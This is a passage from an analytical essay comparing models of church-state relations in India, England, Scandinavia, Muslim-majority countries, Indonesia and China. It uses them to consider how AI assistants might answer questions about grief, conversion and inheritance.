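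A company that makes an AI assistant has no mandate. Believers cannot vote it out or appeal against its answers, and outsiders cannot easily check whether its motives are non-sectarian. A newspaper columnist may call an inheritance rule unjust without a mandate, but a columnist is one named voice among many, while millions of people consult the same assistant. This is a good reason for an assistant not to campaign against religious rules by default, but a much weaker reason to refuse to discuss their fairness with someone who asks.

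Only part of principled distance applies to an AI assistant, because an assistant lacks the state's authority to decide which practices a religion must give up. It can still pay attention to domination within and between religions, and vary its replies when users' situations differ. Its duty is mainly to tell people about their rights, their options and the disagreements inside their own tradition. Where the law itself gives a daughter a smaller inheritance, as in Kerala, knowing her rights will not bring her an equal share.

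An assistant run by a public body, such as an Indian legal-aid authority, could go further. It could urge a daughter in Uttarakhand to claim her equal share and help her do it, because the legislature has already decided the matter. But its mandate would not extend to interpreting the Quran. If it told her that Islam, properly understood, had always required equal shares, it would repeat the judges' mistake of declaring what a religion really teaches.

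## Established churches and moderate secularism in England and Scandinavia

Tariq Modood, a political sociologist at the University of Bristol, rejects Bhargava's view that a secular state needs ends separate from religion's. He thinks a state with an official church can be properly secular and treat its minorities as equals. He uses the term "moderate secularism" for the usual arrangement in north-western Europe, in which the clergy do not govern but the state supports religion as a public good.

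### What establishment consists of

The monarch is the Church of England's supreme governor and promises at the coronation to maintain the church. Twenty-six of its bishops sit in the House of Lords and vote on ordinary laws. The state also has some power over the church, since the prime minister passes the names of new bishops to the monarch and church legislation needs Parliament's approval. Taxes do not fund clergy pay. People who live in a parish can normally marry in its church and ask the vicar to conduct a family funeral, whether or not they attend services.

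Most people in England encounter official Christianity at school. State schools must hold a daily act of worship that is "broadly Christian in nature", according to Chantler-Hicks, in *Government to ‘update’ collective worship guidance for England’s schools*. Parents may withdraw their children, and sixth-formers, who are mostly over 16, may decide for themselves, according to the official guidance, *Collective worship in schools* (1994). Many secondary schools ignore the duty. The duty also applies in Wales, which has had no established church since 1920, so it is not strictly part of establishment.

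The Scandinavian countries began with Lutheran state churches and have loosened the tie by different amounts.

| Country | Legal position of the church | Money | Must the monarch belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Established | Endowments and donations | Yes |
| Denmark | Established by the constitution; Parliament makes its laws, as it has no synod | Members' church tax, plus a state contribution | Yes |
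| Norway | No state religion since 2012; a separate legal body since 2017 | Mostly the state | Yes |
| Sweden | Separate from the state since 2000 | Members' fees, which the tax authority collects | Yes |

Norway's 2012 constitutional amendment kept the Lutheran church as the people's church, with state support, but entitled other religious and life-stance communities to support on equal terms. The Norwegian Humanist Association, whose members are not religious, therefore gets public money in proportion to its size. Denmark keeps the closest tie between church and state of the four countries, although its 2023 law on the treatment of scriptures protects the texts of every recognised religion.

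### Modood's case

In *Moderate secularism*, Modood describes organised religion as a potential public good that the state may help to realise. Churches run schools and care services, bishops contribute to debates on welfare, and people who never attend still feel that the local church is theirs for a wedding or funeral. In a commentary on *Debating secularism*, he compares state support for religion with state support for broadcasting, sport and science. But he holds that religious authority must not control the state and the state must not take over religion, a condition he calls "twin autonomy" in Eurac Research's *Re-thinking Political Secularism*.

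Where one church has privileges that other faiths lack, a government can abolish those privileges or extend them to the others. Modood would rather "pluralise the state-religion link" than cut it. He points to the Inner Cities Religious Council, which a Conservative government created in 1992 to consult several faiths, and to a Christmas broadcast in which Queen Elizabeth II praised religious diversity over film of her visit to a Sikh temple. He also cites Charles's remark, as prince, that he would prefer the title "Defender of Faith" to "Defender of the Faith". Charles kept the old title when he became king. At his coronation in 2023 he swore to maintain the Protestant religion, but Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and Sikh peers handed him some of the regalia.

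The most persuasive part of the case is a story about Modood's father, a devout Muslim. Modood could have skipped Christian worship at his secondary school, as the Jewish pupils did. His father asked what those pupils did instead and learned that some read comics. He told his son to join in, and to say to himself "no, he is not" whenever anyone called Jesus the son of God. His father thought a school with somebody else's religion was better than a school with none. Modood thinks many believers feel the same, and he worries more about a public life in which secular people hold most of the power than about an overbearing church.

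People without a religion fit less easily into this account. In the 2001 census, 72% of people called themselves Christian and fewer than 16% said they had no religion. By 2021 the figures for England and Wales were 46% and 37%. Modood says that unbelievers can value religion as unmusical people can value music. Some can, but a person who has left a strict religious family may have reasons to dislike religion that don't apply to music.

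### Are such states secular enough?

Bhargava agreed with much of this, including that a state can support one church and still be secular. But in *Beyond moderate secularism* (2011), part of an exchange with Modood in The Immanent Frame, he called moderate secularism "irretrievably flawed" because its institutions grew up among Christians, after states had expelled or silenced most religious minorities. He makes much the same objection to the French and American models. He cited a count of 4,700 Church of England, 2,000 Catholic and five Muslim state-funded schools in Britain. England now has a few dozen Muslim ones, so the state is extending support to minority religions, though slowly.

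His other complaint, besides speed, was that extending support means dealing with whoever speaks for a community. He thought the public mostly heard from two kinds of Muslims, the ultra-orthodox and the lapsed. A state that accommodates religion without intervening in it can strengthen community leaders against women or dissenters, so he recommended principled distance to Europe too. Norway has moved a little in this direction. In 2022 it withdrew grants from the Jehovah's Witnesses over their treatment of members who leave, and the Witnesses took the state to court.

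Modood replies that Bhargava is as rigid about establishment as the French and Americans are about separation. He argues that England's church has little power left and often speaks up for other faiths, so disestablishing it would not obviously help a Muslim or a Sikh. This is convincing about the bishops, but it does not answer the point about dissenters, who may be worse off if their community's leaders are given a say in public decisions. *Beyond secularisms of all sorts* (The Immanent Frame, 2011), a third contribution to the exchange, proposes dropping the word "secularism" and arguing directly about constitutional rights and institutions. That would not settle the dispute between Bhargava and Modood, since they differ over what equality requires.

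In *Liberalism's Religion* (2017), Cécile Laborde asks the narrower question of whether a state's symbol implies that some citizens are lesser members. On this view, a state may symbolically recognise a religion if religion does not mark out a vulnerable group in that society, so the same crucifix could be harmless in one country and insulting in another. The test explains why a coat of arms with a cross troubles few people and why a new cross put up to annoy Muslims would be wrong. It is harder to apply to something old and mild, like an Anglican bishop in the House of Lords, which might not bother a Hindu but might bother an atheist a good deal.

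Thompson and Modood responded to this kind of objection in a 2022 article, *Othering, Alienation and Establishment*. They distinguish treating people as outsiders from people's own sense of not belonging, and deny that an official church must cause either. Whether it does has to be investigated in each country. This position is awkward for Modood, who would have to reconsider it if surveys showed that establishment alienated many citizens.

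### Objective, critical and pluralistic

European human-rights law allows countries to keep a state church but limits how their schools may teach. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. In 1976, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Danish parents who objected to compulsory sex education, but held that schools must convey knowledge in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not indoctrinate.

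The leading case on religion is the European Court of Human Rights' *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007). In 1997 Norway merged its lessons on Christianity and on philosophy into one subject. Humanist parents could withdraw children from plainly religious activities without explanation, but for anything else they had to give reasons. The court held, by 9 votes to 8, that Norway had violated their rights. It accepted that a Norwegian curriculum could spend more time on Christianity than on other religions, but found that the subject treated them differently in quality as well as quantity, and that the exemption pushed parents into revealing private convictions.

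In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), Soile Lautsi objected to the crucifixes in her sons' state school. A panel of the European Court of Human Rights agreed with her in 2009, but the Grand Chamber reversed the decision by 15 votes to 2. The majority called the crucifix an "essentially passive symbol", whose influence they did not think comparable to teaching or taking part in worship. They left the choice to Italy because European countries have such different traditions. Critics found it odd to call a religion's central symbol passive. Even if the crucifix is passive, that reasoning does not extend to an AI assistant, which explains, advises and responds to users.

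### The Northern Ireland ruling

A girl with broadly humanist parents started at a state primary school in Northern Ireland at the age of four. Soon she was saying grace at snack time and believed that God had made the world. Her father said that she was learning Christianity, not learning about it. The UK Supreme Court unanimously decided the case, *In the matter of an application by JR87 and another* (2025), in the family's favour.

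Four churches had written the syllabus. It included no religion other than Christianity before secondary school, and it told teachers to help the youngest pupils appreciate that prayer is a way of talking to God. Lord Stephens, who wrote the judgment, thought that leaving the drafting to the churches inevitably led to a lack of pluralism. He used "indoctrination" as a neutral synonym for evangelism, and held that teaching amounts to indoctrination if it is not objective, critical and pluralistic. The family did not have to prove that the government intended to indoctrinate.

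The right to withdraw did not make the syllabus acceptable either. The girl would have been the only child out of 250 to 275 to leave the room, and her parents would probably have had to discuss their beliefs with the school. A four-year-old can hardly manage the silent dissent that Modood's father could teach a teenager.

Sandberg (2025), in *Religious Education in Northern Ireland*, warns that the ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. The court said that the case was not about secularism in schools, that Christianity could remain the main religion pupils study, and that worship could still centre on it. Jeon, in *UK Supreme Court Imposes Secularism in Christian Schools*, suspects that the real target was a Christian framework in public education. The court's statements weigh against that suspicion, but Jeon is right that a confessional syllabus can now be unlawful even if no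 child is forced to attend.

Governments have begun to respond. In February 2026 the Northern Ireland Department of Education announced a review of the syllabus, school inspections and new guidance on withdrawal. In England an education minister, Baroness Smith, promised guidance on worship that would include "objective, pluralistic and critical delivery" but ruled out repealing the worship duty, according to Humanists UK's *Time to update school worship and RE for modern Britain*. Worship is hard to reconcile with critical delivery, and a school that took the guidance seriously might hold assemblies about prayer in which nobody prays.

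England's first national curriculum for religious education is out for consultation until 7 February 2027 (Department for Education, *Education for all*, 2026). It would treat humanism "equally alongside the major religions", according to Humanists UK (*Humanists champion ‘historic’ plan to teach humanism alongside religions*, 2026). State schools with a religious character, a third of the total, would keep their own arrangements (RE Hubs, *Historic Day for Religious Education in England*). By contrast, Reform UK, a right-wing party, wants to require every school to have pupils regularly sing hymns, with "consequences" for schools that don't (Humanists UK, *Suella Braverman promises ‘consequences’ if pupils don’t sing Christian hymns*, 2026).

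### Broadcasting to everyone

A curriculum is a programme over years, and an assistant's reply may last thirty seconds. British broadcasting is the closer comparison, because a general channel speaks about faith to people of every belief without belonging to one. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a section on religion in its Broadcasting Code. Its rules for religious programmes include these:

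- The audience must be able to tell which religion a programme is about.
- Programmes must not promote religious beliefs "by stealth".
- Television programmes must not seek recruits, except on specialist religious channels.
- Programmes must not exploit the susceptibilities of the audience, or abuse the beliefs of a religion's followers.

The BBC still broadcasts hymns and sermons, and its breakfast radio news has a daily slot, *Thought for the Day*, for speakers from several faiths. The slot excludes humanists, and the BBC's governing body rejected complaints about this in 2009. Modood complains instead that the BBC works hard to represent women and ethnic minorities among its staff and viewers but is "religion-blind" towards faith communities.

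The Code does not apply to AI assistants, but its rule against promoting religious views by stealth suits them well. When a bishop says on the radio that the dead are with God, listeners know they are hearing a bishop's view. When an assistant tells a mourner "your father is at peace now", it conveys a belief about the afterlife in what sounds like ordinary kindness. Telling her that he lives on only in her memory conveys unbelief in the same way. The rule against exploiting susceptibilities fits too, since someone who has barely slept for a month is easy to influence.

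### The parish church and the grief request

If an English council's assistant received the grief request, moderate secularism would let it go further than the French town hall's. After the advice on sleep, doctors and bereavement charities, it could say unprompted that many people find help in a religious community or from a humanist celebrant. Modood would probably think it strange to leave this out, because churches do so much of the country's work with the dying and bereaved.

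The European standard appears to allow an assistant to name the parish church first, because giving more attention to the main local religion is a difference of quantity. Doing so is also reasonable in practice, since almost every address in England falls within a parish whose clergy are supposed to serve everyone living there. This reasoning does not extend to differences of quality. For example, "Your parish church can help, and Muslims may wish to contact a mosque" treats the Christian option as everyone's and the mosque as a special case. That sentence would fail Laborde's test even if the developer meant no harm by it.

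The practical reason is also weaker in some places than others. In Leicester, about a quarter of people called themselves Christian in 2021, and nearly as many Muslim. A council there that listed the church first out of habit would be doing what Bhargava criticizes. If it instead listed places by how near they are and whether they are open to anyone, the church would often still come first, but for a reason a Hindu resident could accept.

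A private assistant has no such duty to be pluralistic, since the Convention binds states. Still, the Northern Ireland ruling gives its developer reason not to rely on users to state their religion or ask the assistant to leave religion out. Such an opt-out does little for people who must first notice the slant and then disclose what they believe, and someone in mourning is unlikely to bother. The parallel is imperfect, because a user in a private chat avoids the stigma of being the one child sent out of the room. The user still has to disclose their beliefs, however, and does so to a company.

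### With no church to extend outward from

Modood's method starts from a church that already has privileges. Other groups ask for the same privileges, and the state extends them one at a time. A general assistant with users in a hundred countries has no such church to start from. If its developer started from English habits, users in Lahore or Lyon would get an assistant shaped by another country's history.

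Parts of the model still apply without an established church. One is its claim that religion can be a good, which helpers should mention as readily as exercise or friends. Another is its preference for extending support for religion to more groups over withdrawing it. If an assistant brings up prayer with Christian users but not with Sikhs, it could be made fair by dropping prayer or by bringing it up with both groups, and Modood would choose to include both.

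Norway pays each faith community according to its membership and requires a group to have at least 50 members to qualify. An AI assistant replying to a grieving stranger has only three or four sentences and no register of members to help it decide which other communities to include. If it names the five largest religions, it leaves out Pagans and Jains. If it says only "a faith community, if you have one", it leaves nobody out but gives little help. Asking the mourner whether she has a tradition she would like to draw on solves this for her, but a French official would never ask that question.

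## Constitutions that name Islam or belief in God

Indonesian officials routinely ask citizens their religion, because it goes on the identity card that everyone must hold from the age of 17. Indonesia's constitution bases the state on belief in one God but does not name a religion. The constitutions of many other Muslim-majority countries name Islam, and some of these countries let judges strike down laws that conflict with it. Naming a religion is not unusual. Denmark's constitution, for example, names the Lutheran church. Whether religion limits the laws that an elected parliament may pass matters more than whether the constitution names one.

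### From symbol to veto

| Country | What the constitution provides | Effect on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Islam is the religion of the federation | Little direct effect |
| Egypt | The principles of Islamic law are the chief source of legislation | Judges can strike down newer laws that contradict settled Islamic rules |
| Pakistan | No law may be "repugnant" to the injunctions of Islam | A special Islamic court can strike down many laws |
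| Senegal | The republic is secular | None |

In 1988 Malaysia's highest court refused to strike down the death penalty for drug trafficking as un-Islamic, reasoning that the constitution's clause on Islam concerned rituals and ceremonies. Other provisions affect Muslims much more because they let each state run Islamic courts for marriage, inheritance and religious offences.

Egypt strengthened its clause in 1980, when President Anwar Sadat had it amended to make Islamic principles the principal source of legislation rather than a principal source. Dozens of petitions followed against laws on interest, alcohol, gambling and divorce, according to *Constitutional Islamization and Human Rights* (Ahmed and Ginsburg, 2014). Egypt's constitutional court limited the amendment's effect by exempting older laws and requiring parliament to respect only those Islamic rules whose authority and meaning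 are certain. In 1996 it upheld a ban on face veils in schools. Lombardi and Brown, in *Do Constitutions Requiring Adherence to Shari'a Threaten Human Rights?*, use Egypt to show how judges can reconcile such a clause with liberal rights, but their argument depends on having judges who want to do so.

Pakistan's constitution bars laws that are repugnant to Islam. In 2022 the country's Federal Shariat Court ordered the government to remove interest from the financial system by the end of 2027.

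Senegal is about 97% Muslim, but its constitution, like France's, describes the republic as "secular, democratic and social". Its first president, Léopold Sédar Senghor, was Catholic. The state helps organise the pilgrimage to Mecca and subsidises Catholic schools, so Senegal has not adopted French secularism in full.

### Why the clauses often arrive with rights

Dawood Ahmed and Tom Ginsburg compared constitutions written since 1789 and found clauses that put Islamic law above ordinary legislation in 38 constitutions from 19 countries. When a new constitution introduced such a clause, it also contained more rights than the one it replaced, except in Afghanistan in 1931 and Mauritania in 1985. The average gain was 20.5 rights from a list of 117. Iran's constitution listed one right in 1906 and 48 a year later, when it gained the first repugnancy clause, which bars laws that contradict Islam.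 The constitution of the Maldives went from 18 rights to 72 when it gained such a clause in 2008.

Ahmed and Ginsburg explain the pairing of Islam clauses with lists of rights mainly as the result of bargaining. Liberals and Islamists may both want to limit a ruler, but neither group trusts the other or knows who will win the next election. Liberals therefore ask for a list of rights, Islamists ask for a clause protecting Islam, and both leave future courts to settle conflicts between the two. On this account, the clause is often a concession liberals make to get a freer constitution, not a sign that clergy have taken over.

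They also trace the repugnancy clause to the British Empire. Colonial courts applied local customs unless they were "repugnant to natural justice, equity and good conscience". The idea probably reached Iran from neighbouring India, with Islam replacing British morality as the standard. Countries that Britain once ruled are still more likely to have such clauses.

The count covers rights on paper, as Ahmed and Ginsburg acknowledge. Constitutions everywhere have also gained rights over time, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Shirvani (2026), in *Beyond the Secular Binary*, raises the deeper objection that a right required to conform to Islam depends on how judges interpret Islam. In the 1990s, for example, Islamist lawyers sued to end the marriage of the Egyptian scholar Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd, using a doctrine that let any Muslim sue to defend God's rights. A civil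 court found that his writings on the Quran made him an apostate. Because a Muslim woman may not be married to a non-Muslim, the court divorced him from his wife against the wishes of both. The couple moved to the Netherlands.

### Indonesia's belief in one God

Indonesia has more Muslims than almost any other country, but its founders decided against an Islamic state. In 1945 they drafted a preamble that obliged Muslims to follow Islamic law. Leaders from the largely Christian east objected, and the day after independence the drafters removed the obligation, along with a rule that the president must be Muslim. They kept Pancasila, the state's five founding principles. The first is belief in one God, and the others are humanity, national unity, democracy guided by deliberation, and social justice.

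Indonesia supports six religions: Islam, Protestantism, Catholicism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Confucianism. Its religion ministry funds and oversees their schools. Some had to adapt to the state's first principle, belief in one God. Balinese leaders presented their island's rites as a form of Hinduism with one supreme God, and Buddhist leaders identified a primordial Buddha as their supreme God. Confucianism lost its recognition in 1979 and regained it in 2000.

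In Indonesia, followers of several hundred indigenous and mystical faiths had to leave the religion line on their identity cards blank. Human Rights Watch (2017) explained that they could be accused of atheism if they left the line blank, or of lying if they named one of the six officially recognized religions. Many also had trouble registering marriages. In November 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that the word "religion" in the civil registration law must include these beliefs. Their followers may now register under one general label, "follower of a belief", without naming their own faith.

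The Jakarta Post (2017) reported the Court's view that religion and native belief are different but equal. The semi-official Indonesian Ulama Council objected that this offended Muslims by putting native faiths on the same level as Islam, according to the Hudson Institute. Butt (2020), in *Constitutional Recognition of “Beliefs” in Indonesia*, calls the decision "muddled and inconsistent" because it does not clearly give beliefs the same constitutional protection as religions.

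### Godly nationalism and its defenders

The political scientist Jeremy Menchik calls the Indonesian model "godly nationalism". *Productive Intolerance* (Menchik 2015) defines this as a national community that shares a belief in God, which the state promotes together with religious organisations. Citizens must believe in God, but they may choose among the approved paths.

Defenders say this makes Indonesia neither secular nor theocratic. In a 2025 judgment, the Constitutional Court described a third type of state, which links government with several religions and draws on their shared values. Defenders can point out that the state funds Hindu and Catholic institutions and has no official church or mosque, although nearly nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim. Mohammad Natsir, a Muslim prime minister of the early 1950s, argued that devout Muslims protect Christians better than secular nationalists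 do, because Muslims and Christians share a devotion to God.

In 2009 activists asked Indonesia's Constitutional Court to strike down a 1965 decree against "deviant" interpretations of religion, which also serves as a blasphemy law. At the 2010 hearings, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu representatives defended the decree as a protection for small religions, while the national Protestant and Catholic councils wanted it revoked or revised. The court upheld it by 8 to 1.

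Menchik's explanation, which is less favourable to the defenders, is that excluding some believers helps to unite the rest. Many Muslims reject the Ahmadis for regarding their movement's founder as a prophet, and opposition to them brings together organisations that disagree about much else. In his 2010 survey, 75% of leaders of Muhammadiyah and 59% of leaders of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's two largest Muslim organisations, said that no Ahmadi should be allowed to become mayor of Jakarta. The same leaders were more willing to give political and religious freedom to Christians and Hindus.

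At the 2010 hearings, the chief justice asked each witness's religion and swore the witness in accordingly. Sardy, a follower of a native faith, asked to swear on Pancasila, the principle meant to include every believer. The courtroom laughed, and the chief justice replied that there was no such oath.

### No right to have no religion

Raymond Kamil and Teguh Sugiharto later asked the Constitutional Court to recognise a right to follow no religion. They wanted to be able to leave the religion line blank, marry without a religious rite, and decline religious education. They said they believed in God but belonged to no organised faith. They also quoted Agus Salim, a Muslim leader who helped write the 1945 compromise and later said it protected even people who denied God.

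The Court rejected their petition on 3 January 2025, calling the constitution "godly" and holding that freedom of religion does not include freedom to have none. It considered this restriction proportionate because citizens could still choose their religion or belief. It added that human rights in Indonesia are neither liberal nor universal and must fit the nation's religious character.

Usman Hamid, Amnesty International's Indonesian director, replied that requiring a person to have a religion is coercion, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids (Muzzaki and Amirullah, 2025, *Amnesty says court ruling obliging citizens to have a religion conflicts with UN conventions*). Indonesia has ratified the covenant. The Court's argument about proportion is also weak, because a choice among religions does not accommodate someone who wants none of them. The two petitioners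 already accepted the first principle of Pancasila and still lost, so in practice the state requires membership of a recognised category as well as belief in God.

Abdul Mu'ti, the minister for schools, called the ruling "very appropriate", according to the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2025). He had earlier written a book on Muhammadiyah schools that provide Christian pupils with Christian teachers. Godly nationalism combines tolerance of other religions with a refusal to recognise irreligion, and many of its supporters sincerely hold both positions.

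Indonesia criminalises public incitement to abandon religion, but not unbelief itself. In 2012 a court sentenced Alexander Aan, a civil servant, to 30 months in prison after he shared atheist material on Facebook, as DW reported. Marriage is a more common difficulty, because the law recognises a marriage only if it follows the couple's religion. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected another challenge to that rule, according to its *Ban on Interfaith Marriages in Marriage Law Ruled Constitutional* (2026).

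Modood wants European states to extend their links with one church to other faiths. Indonesia has gone further than England in doing so, and its experience shows two problems with this approach. Groups that already have recognition may object when another group seeks it, and people without a religion have nothing for the state to recognise. Norway avoids the second problem by funding humanists.

### Stepan's twin tolerations

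Alfred Stepan, a political scientist at Columbia University who died in 2017, denied that a democracy has to be secular. He thought that it needs two kinds of restraint, which he called the "twin tolerations". Stepan, in *Tunisia’s Transition and the Twin Tolerations*, defines them as follows:

- Religious citizens let elected officials legislate and govern, without denying their authority on grounds such as "Only God, not man, can make laws".
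- Officials let religious citizens express their views and take part in politics as a matter of right, as long as these citizens respect the law and other people's constitutional rights.

A state with an established church can meet both conditions, and several stable European democracies have established churches. Even a strictly secular state may fail the second condition if it bans religious parties or controls sermons.

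Stepan's main example was Tunisia after its 2011 revolution. Ennahda, the Islamist party that won the first free election, agreed to leave Islamic law out of the new constitution and later gave up office peacefully. The democracy did not last. President Kais Saied, who did not come from a religious party, suspended parliament in 2021, and his 2022 constitution requires the state to pursue the purposes of Islam. Tunisia supports Stepan's claim that Islamists can practise the first toleration, but it also shows that the two tolerations are not enough to sustain a democracy.

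Pakistan's repugnancy clause fits poorly with the first toleration, since it lets judges overrule parliament on the grounds that a law conflicts with Islam. Judges in secular democracies also overrule parliaments, but they rely on a constitution that citizens can amend. Indonesia does better on the first toleration, because its parliament makes the law and its religious organisations accept the result. But it fails the second toleration in its treatment of the Ahmadis, because several local governments have closed their mosques.

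Stepan's definition is less helpful to atheists because it protects them only through "other citizens' constitutional rights", and Indonesia's Constitutional Court has decided that these do not include a right to have no religion. Someone who wants to defend Kamil and Sugiharto needs an argument from freedom of conscience, such as Kintzler's claim that the right not to belong comes first.

### State-backed assistants

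Saudi Arabia and Qatar have funded their own AI assistants. HUMAIN Chat, which runs on the Arabic model ALLAM 34B, comes from a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN (2025) announced it as an assistant for 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims, "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". More than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model.

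The announcement presents Islam as a culture that the assistant knows well. It does not explain how the assistant handles disagreements among Muslims, for example about music or whether a woman needs a guardian's consent to marry. It does not identify a school of Islamic law or say whether the experts included religious scholars. About one Saudi citizen in ten is Shia, and about four in ten residents are foreigners, many of them Hindus or Christians. Describing Shia practices in terms that Shia users would accept matters more than fluency.

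A research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University developed Qatar's Fanar model with funding from the communications ministry. Its developers' 2025 technical report describes a separate component for religious questions, which retrieves Islamic texts that the model uses in its answer. Users can check an answer more easily if it relies on texts they can look up. But whoever selects the texts influences which opinions users receive, much as a ministry influences what worshippers hear when it approves sermons.

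Companies lead the equivalent efforts in Southeast Asia. Zetrix AI, a Malaysian firm, markets its assistant NurAI as aligned with Islamic law. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo promote Sahabat-AI mainly as a model for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. Indonesia has therefore not produced an assistant known chiefly for its religion, although its constitution requires belief in God.

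### The conversion and inheritance requests

The consequences of leaving Islam, and a Muslim daughter's share of an inheritance, vary a good deal among the countries in this section.

| Country | Leaving Islam for another religion | Daughter's share if a Muslim parent leaves no will |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Usually needs an Islamic court's agreement; some states punish the attempt | Half of a son's |
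| Egypt | Not a crime in itself, but officials normally refuse to register it | Half of a son's |
| Pakistan | No statute forbids it, but converts risk violence or a blasphemy charge | Half of a son's |
| Indonesia | Lawful; the convert can change the identity card | Half of a son's in the religious courts, unless the heirs agree otherwise |
| Senegal | Lawful | Equal to a son's, unless the parent showed a wish to follow Islamic rules |

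Lina Joy, a Malaysian woman, left Islam, was baptised in 1998 and wanted to marry a Christian. Officials would not remove "Islam" from her identity card without a certificate from an Islamic court, and she could not marry him while it stayed there. In 2007 Malaysia's highest court ruled against her by 2 to 1. Someone in her position who sent the conversion request would need to know this before telling an official, an employer or her family.

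An assistant that doesn't know the user's country should therefore say early in its reply that the law may matter a great deal, and offer specifics if she names the country. The warning should also cover conversion to Islam. A Malaysian Christian who converts to Islam to marry may find it very hard to leave if the marriage ends. Swapping the religions in the request remains a good test of bias, but fair replies will contain different warnings where the law treats the two conversions differently.

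The conversation itself may also put users at risk. HUMAIN promotes its assistant as running entirely on servers in Saudi Arabia, which is an advantage for businesses that worry about foreign access to their data. But judges in Saudi Arabia can treat apostasy as a capital crime, and a user there who asks the assistant whether to leave Islam would create a record that the courts could obtain. Using a foreign company's assistant reduces this risk but does not remove it, because foreign companies also answer some government requests for data.

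A public assistant in Indonesia could help a user compare the recognised religions, since converting from one to another is lawful. If it followed the Constitutional Court's reasoning, it would not present having no religion as an equal choice. A private assistant has no duty to promote the first principle of Pancasila, and leaving out that choice would mislead a user who is losing her faith.

An assistant answering the inheritance request would usually have to tell a Muslim daughter in Malaysia, Egypt or Pakistan that her family is right about both classical doctrine and the law. Muslims still disagree about whether the inheritance rule is just. In 2018 Tunisia's president proposed equal shares by default, with parents free to choose the Islamic division instead, but parliament never passed the bill. Abu Zayd had argued that the Quran improved women's position in its own time and pointed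 towards equality, and his opponents used this argument against him. An assistant can explain his argument privately to a user in Cairo, but it should mention the risk if she wants help publishing it.

The user's own religion may not settle which inheritance rule applies. Egyptian courts often applied Islamic shares to Christians until Huda Nasrallah, a Coptic lawyer, won an inheritance equal to her brothers' in 2019. In Indonesia, Muslim heirs may divide an estate equally if each first understands what the Islamic rules would give them, so a daughter there may need help talking with her family more than help with a lawsuit.

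Many daughters receive less than the half of a brother's share that the Islamic rule gives them, because relatives press them to give up their inheritance altogether. Pakistan made it a crime in 2011 to deprive a woman of her inheritance by deceit or other illegal means, and Egypt criminalised withholding an heir's share in 2017. For a daughter whose brothers intend to keep everything, the Islamic rule is the strongest argument she has, in court and at home. An AI assistant that only criticised the rule as unequal would fail to tell her that she could use it to claim her share.

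## State supervision of religion in China and its effect on Chinese AI models

China, like Indonesia, has an official list of religions, but it does not require anyone to believe. The governing Communist Party is atheist and forbids its roughly 100 million members to practise a religion. Other citizens may believe what they like, but the state decides which organisations may hold worship, preach and publish. Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese rules on religion can therefore influence the models' answers in countries where those rules do not apply.

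### The official case

The Chinese government defends its policy most fully in *China's Policies and Practices on Protecting Freedom of Religious Belief* (2018), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. According to the white paper, every citizen may choose a religion, change it or have none, and believers and unbelievers have the same rights. The white paper also states that the state protects "normal" religious activities, gives no religion special privileges, and manages only matters that affect the public interest. Article 36 of the constitution bars anyone from compelling a citizen to believe or not to believe.

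Religions in China must also be independent of foreign control. The government argues that colonial powers long controlled and used Catholicism and Protestantism there, and that Chinese believers responded by choosing to run their own churches. The grievance has a historical basis, since Western powers won rights for missionaries through treaties they imposed after nineteenth-century wars.

Finally, officials "actively guide" religions to adapt to socialist society and Chinese culture, a policy they call Sinicisation. In the white paper, the government asks believers to "be subordinate to and serve the overall interests of the nation" and asks religious groups to support the Party's leadership.

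The government says China has nearly 200 million believers and 144,000 registered places of worship, and that 80 million Bibles have been printed for its churches. It has also brought almost all clergy into the social security system, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to suppress religion.

### Registration, licences and clergy

China recognises Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. Seven national organisations represent them, two each for Catholics and Protestants. Many people also follow folk beliefs outside these religions. The government banned the spiritual movement Falun Gong in 1999 as a *xie jiao*, or heterodox teaching. It does not count such groups as religions, so it can still say that it bans no religion.

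Under the State Council's *Regulations on Religious Affairs* (2017), in force since February 2018, these organisations interpret doctrine and help the government carry out its policies. A group needs official approval before building a place of worship and a certificate before opening it. Collective worship must generally take place in registered venues, and officials can close unauthorised venues and fine their organisers. Nobody may spread religion in any school except a religious college. French law, by contrast, lets private Catholic schools teach the faith.

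Rules for religious content on the internet followed in March 2022. *Crackdown on Religious Content on the Internet Coming March 1, 2022* (Hu, 2021) translates them into English for Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of Chinese religious policy. Only organisations legally established in mainland China can get a licence to provide religious information online, and licensed groups may preach only on their own sites and apps. Nobody else may preach online or broadcast worship, and the rules forbid inducing minors to believe.

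The text requires a licence for apps that offer the public religious doctrine or knowledge, and WeChat's *Policy and Regulation Basis* repeats this rule to developers on the messaging platform. The rule is broad, though it does not go as far as Hu's commentary, which claims that all other references to religion online are now illegal. An AI assistant that explains the Sermon on the Mount does something very similar to what these apps do. Chinese assistants do answer such questions, so regulators apparently do not read the rule that literally, although its wording would allow them to.

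In September 2025, the religious affairs administration issued an 18-article code on clergy's online conduct to keep order in the digital religious sphere, according to *Nation issues online conduct rules for clergy* (Li, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Clergy may not preach in short videos or WeChat groups, raise money online to build temples, or run online "meditation" and "healing" courses.

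Zhu (2025), in *Holy Firewalls*, interprets Article 16, which covers generative AI, as a ban on using AI to produce religious content. In Zhu's translation, however, clergy must not use AI to "preach, produce, publish, or disseminate illegal information", and "illegal" may apply to all four verbs, so that the ban covers only illegal content. On that reading, a monk could have an AI assistant tidy a sermon for his temple's licensed website, but could not post it to his personal account.

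### Xinjiang and Tibet

Decoding China's *Freedom of religion* points out that the constitution protects freedom of religious *belief*, but the Party-state defines which religious activities are "normal" and therefore protected. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghur Muslims live, a 2017 regulation listed full-face veils and "irregular" beards among the signs of extremism.

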